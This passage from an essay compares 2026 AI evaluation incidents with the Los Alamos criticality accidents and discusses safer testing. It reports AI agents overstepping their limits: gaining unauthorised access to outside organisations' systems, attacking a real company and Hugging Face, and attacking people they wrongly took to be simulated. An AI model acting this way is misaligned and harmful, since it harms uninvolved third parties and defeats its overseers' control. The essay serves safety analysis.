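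AISI (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. Its first report said more cautiously that the investigation had found no evidence of harm and that some actions had a limited effect. It also said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped an attempt, and that the margin was narrow.

The institute observed a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It was also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged it to look for one that wasn't permitted. But agents sometimes looked for such solutions even when the instructions were correct.

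In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out more. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Evaluation awareness can make a model seem safer than it is, but here a mistaken belief that everything was a test may have put real people at risk. The experiments cannot show what the model believed during the original incident. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as evidence of a problem even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

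### Tests that were open by mistake

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a third set of cases, four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet.

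Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and reported them on 30 July. In August it checked some transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts picked out by an initial scan, so this search depended on AI judgement too.

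### What the accidents have in common

In all of these cases, the danger came from the surroundings of the thing under test. The Anthropic incidents are the clearest AI example, because the testers wrongly believed the environment was closed. OpenAI also relied on a closed environment. The UK institute knew its environment was open, but treated the internet as a source of tools rather than a place where an agent could do damage.

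The comparison with Los Alamos is a loose one. Daghlian and Slotin knew that a piece of reflector, though harmless on a shelf, was dangerous beside the core, because they were measuring its effect there. They relied on being able to keep it where they wanted it. The June 1945 accident is a little closer to the AI cases, because the physicists misjudged how much effect the surroundings would have.

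The two kinds of test differ most in what protects people when something goes wrong. Radiation weakens with distance, as the doses in Slotin's laboratory showed, so working from a quarter of a mile away protected the operators whatever mistake they made. An agent connected to the internet can reach a server on another continent as easily as one in the next room. Isolation is the nearest substitute for distance, but it fails if it has a single gap, and an agent, unlike radiation, may search for one.

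The people at risk at Los Alamos were mostly experimenters who knew the dangers, although the guard and some of Slotin's audience had less say in whether to take the risk. Hugging Face and the maintainer of the open-source project, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in a test and did not know one was under way.

AI testers have one advantage, which is more time to intervene. Slotin's core released its radiation before he could move his hand. The attack on Hugging Face took days, and someone watching could have stopped it. But testers had nothing like the detector that clicked faster as the core approached criticality. At the UK institute, staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had started acting outside their task three days earlier. In Anthropic's case, about seven months passed between the earliest incident and its discovery.

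### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company is isolating risky work more thoroughly and restricting internet access. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

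The AI Security Institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Los Alamos reached much the same conclusion in 1946. It stopped relying on experimenters to keep their hands steady and arranged its tests so that a slip would not kill anyone.

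Governments have responded mainly with guidance. Australia published *Securing AI testing environments*, and Lu cites joint advice from three US agencies on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AISI, says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. The institute wants to help the industry agree on good practice, not to impose requirements. Developers therefore still have a lot of discretion over how safely they test. Most public evidence about the new precautions comes from the organisations that adopted them.

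### Whether narrow tests avoid the problem

Supporters of component testing can reply that these incidents have little to do with the tests they want to run. These incidents all involved agents that worked for long periods with powerful tools on tasks that required breaking into something. Sending a hundred queries to a retrieval system, or asking a model to write a single function, does not carry a comparable risk, provided the component cannot access anything outside the test.

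I think this reply is right about most component tests, but only if testers limit what the component can reach, and giving it a small task does not do that. OpenAI's agents were each told to exploit one weakness in one program, and hundreds of them still ended up attacking another company. Testers also need to confirm that the component has no outside access, even when the test was designed that way, as the tests set up by Anthropic's partner were.

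Isolating a test can also make it less informative. One step in RepliBench, the self-replication tests, is to buy computing power. A tester can use an imitation provider, but a model that succeeds with the imitation might fail with a real one, or the other way round. The UK institute allowed internet access because a model without it might have seemed less capable than it was.

If OpenAI's isolation had held, the evaluation would have harmed nobody. The company would have learned how well each agent could attack software, but not that hundreds of them would join an attack on a real company once others had started it.
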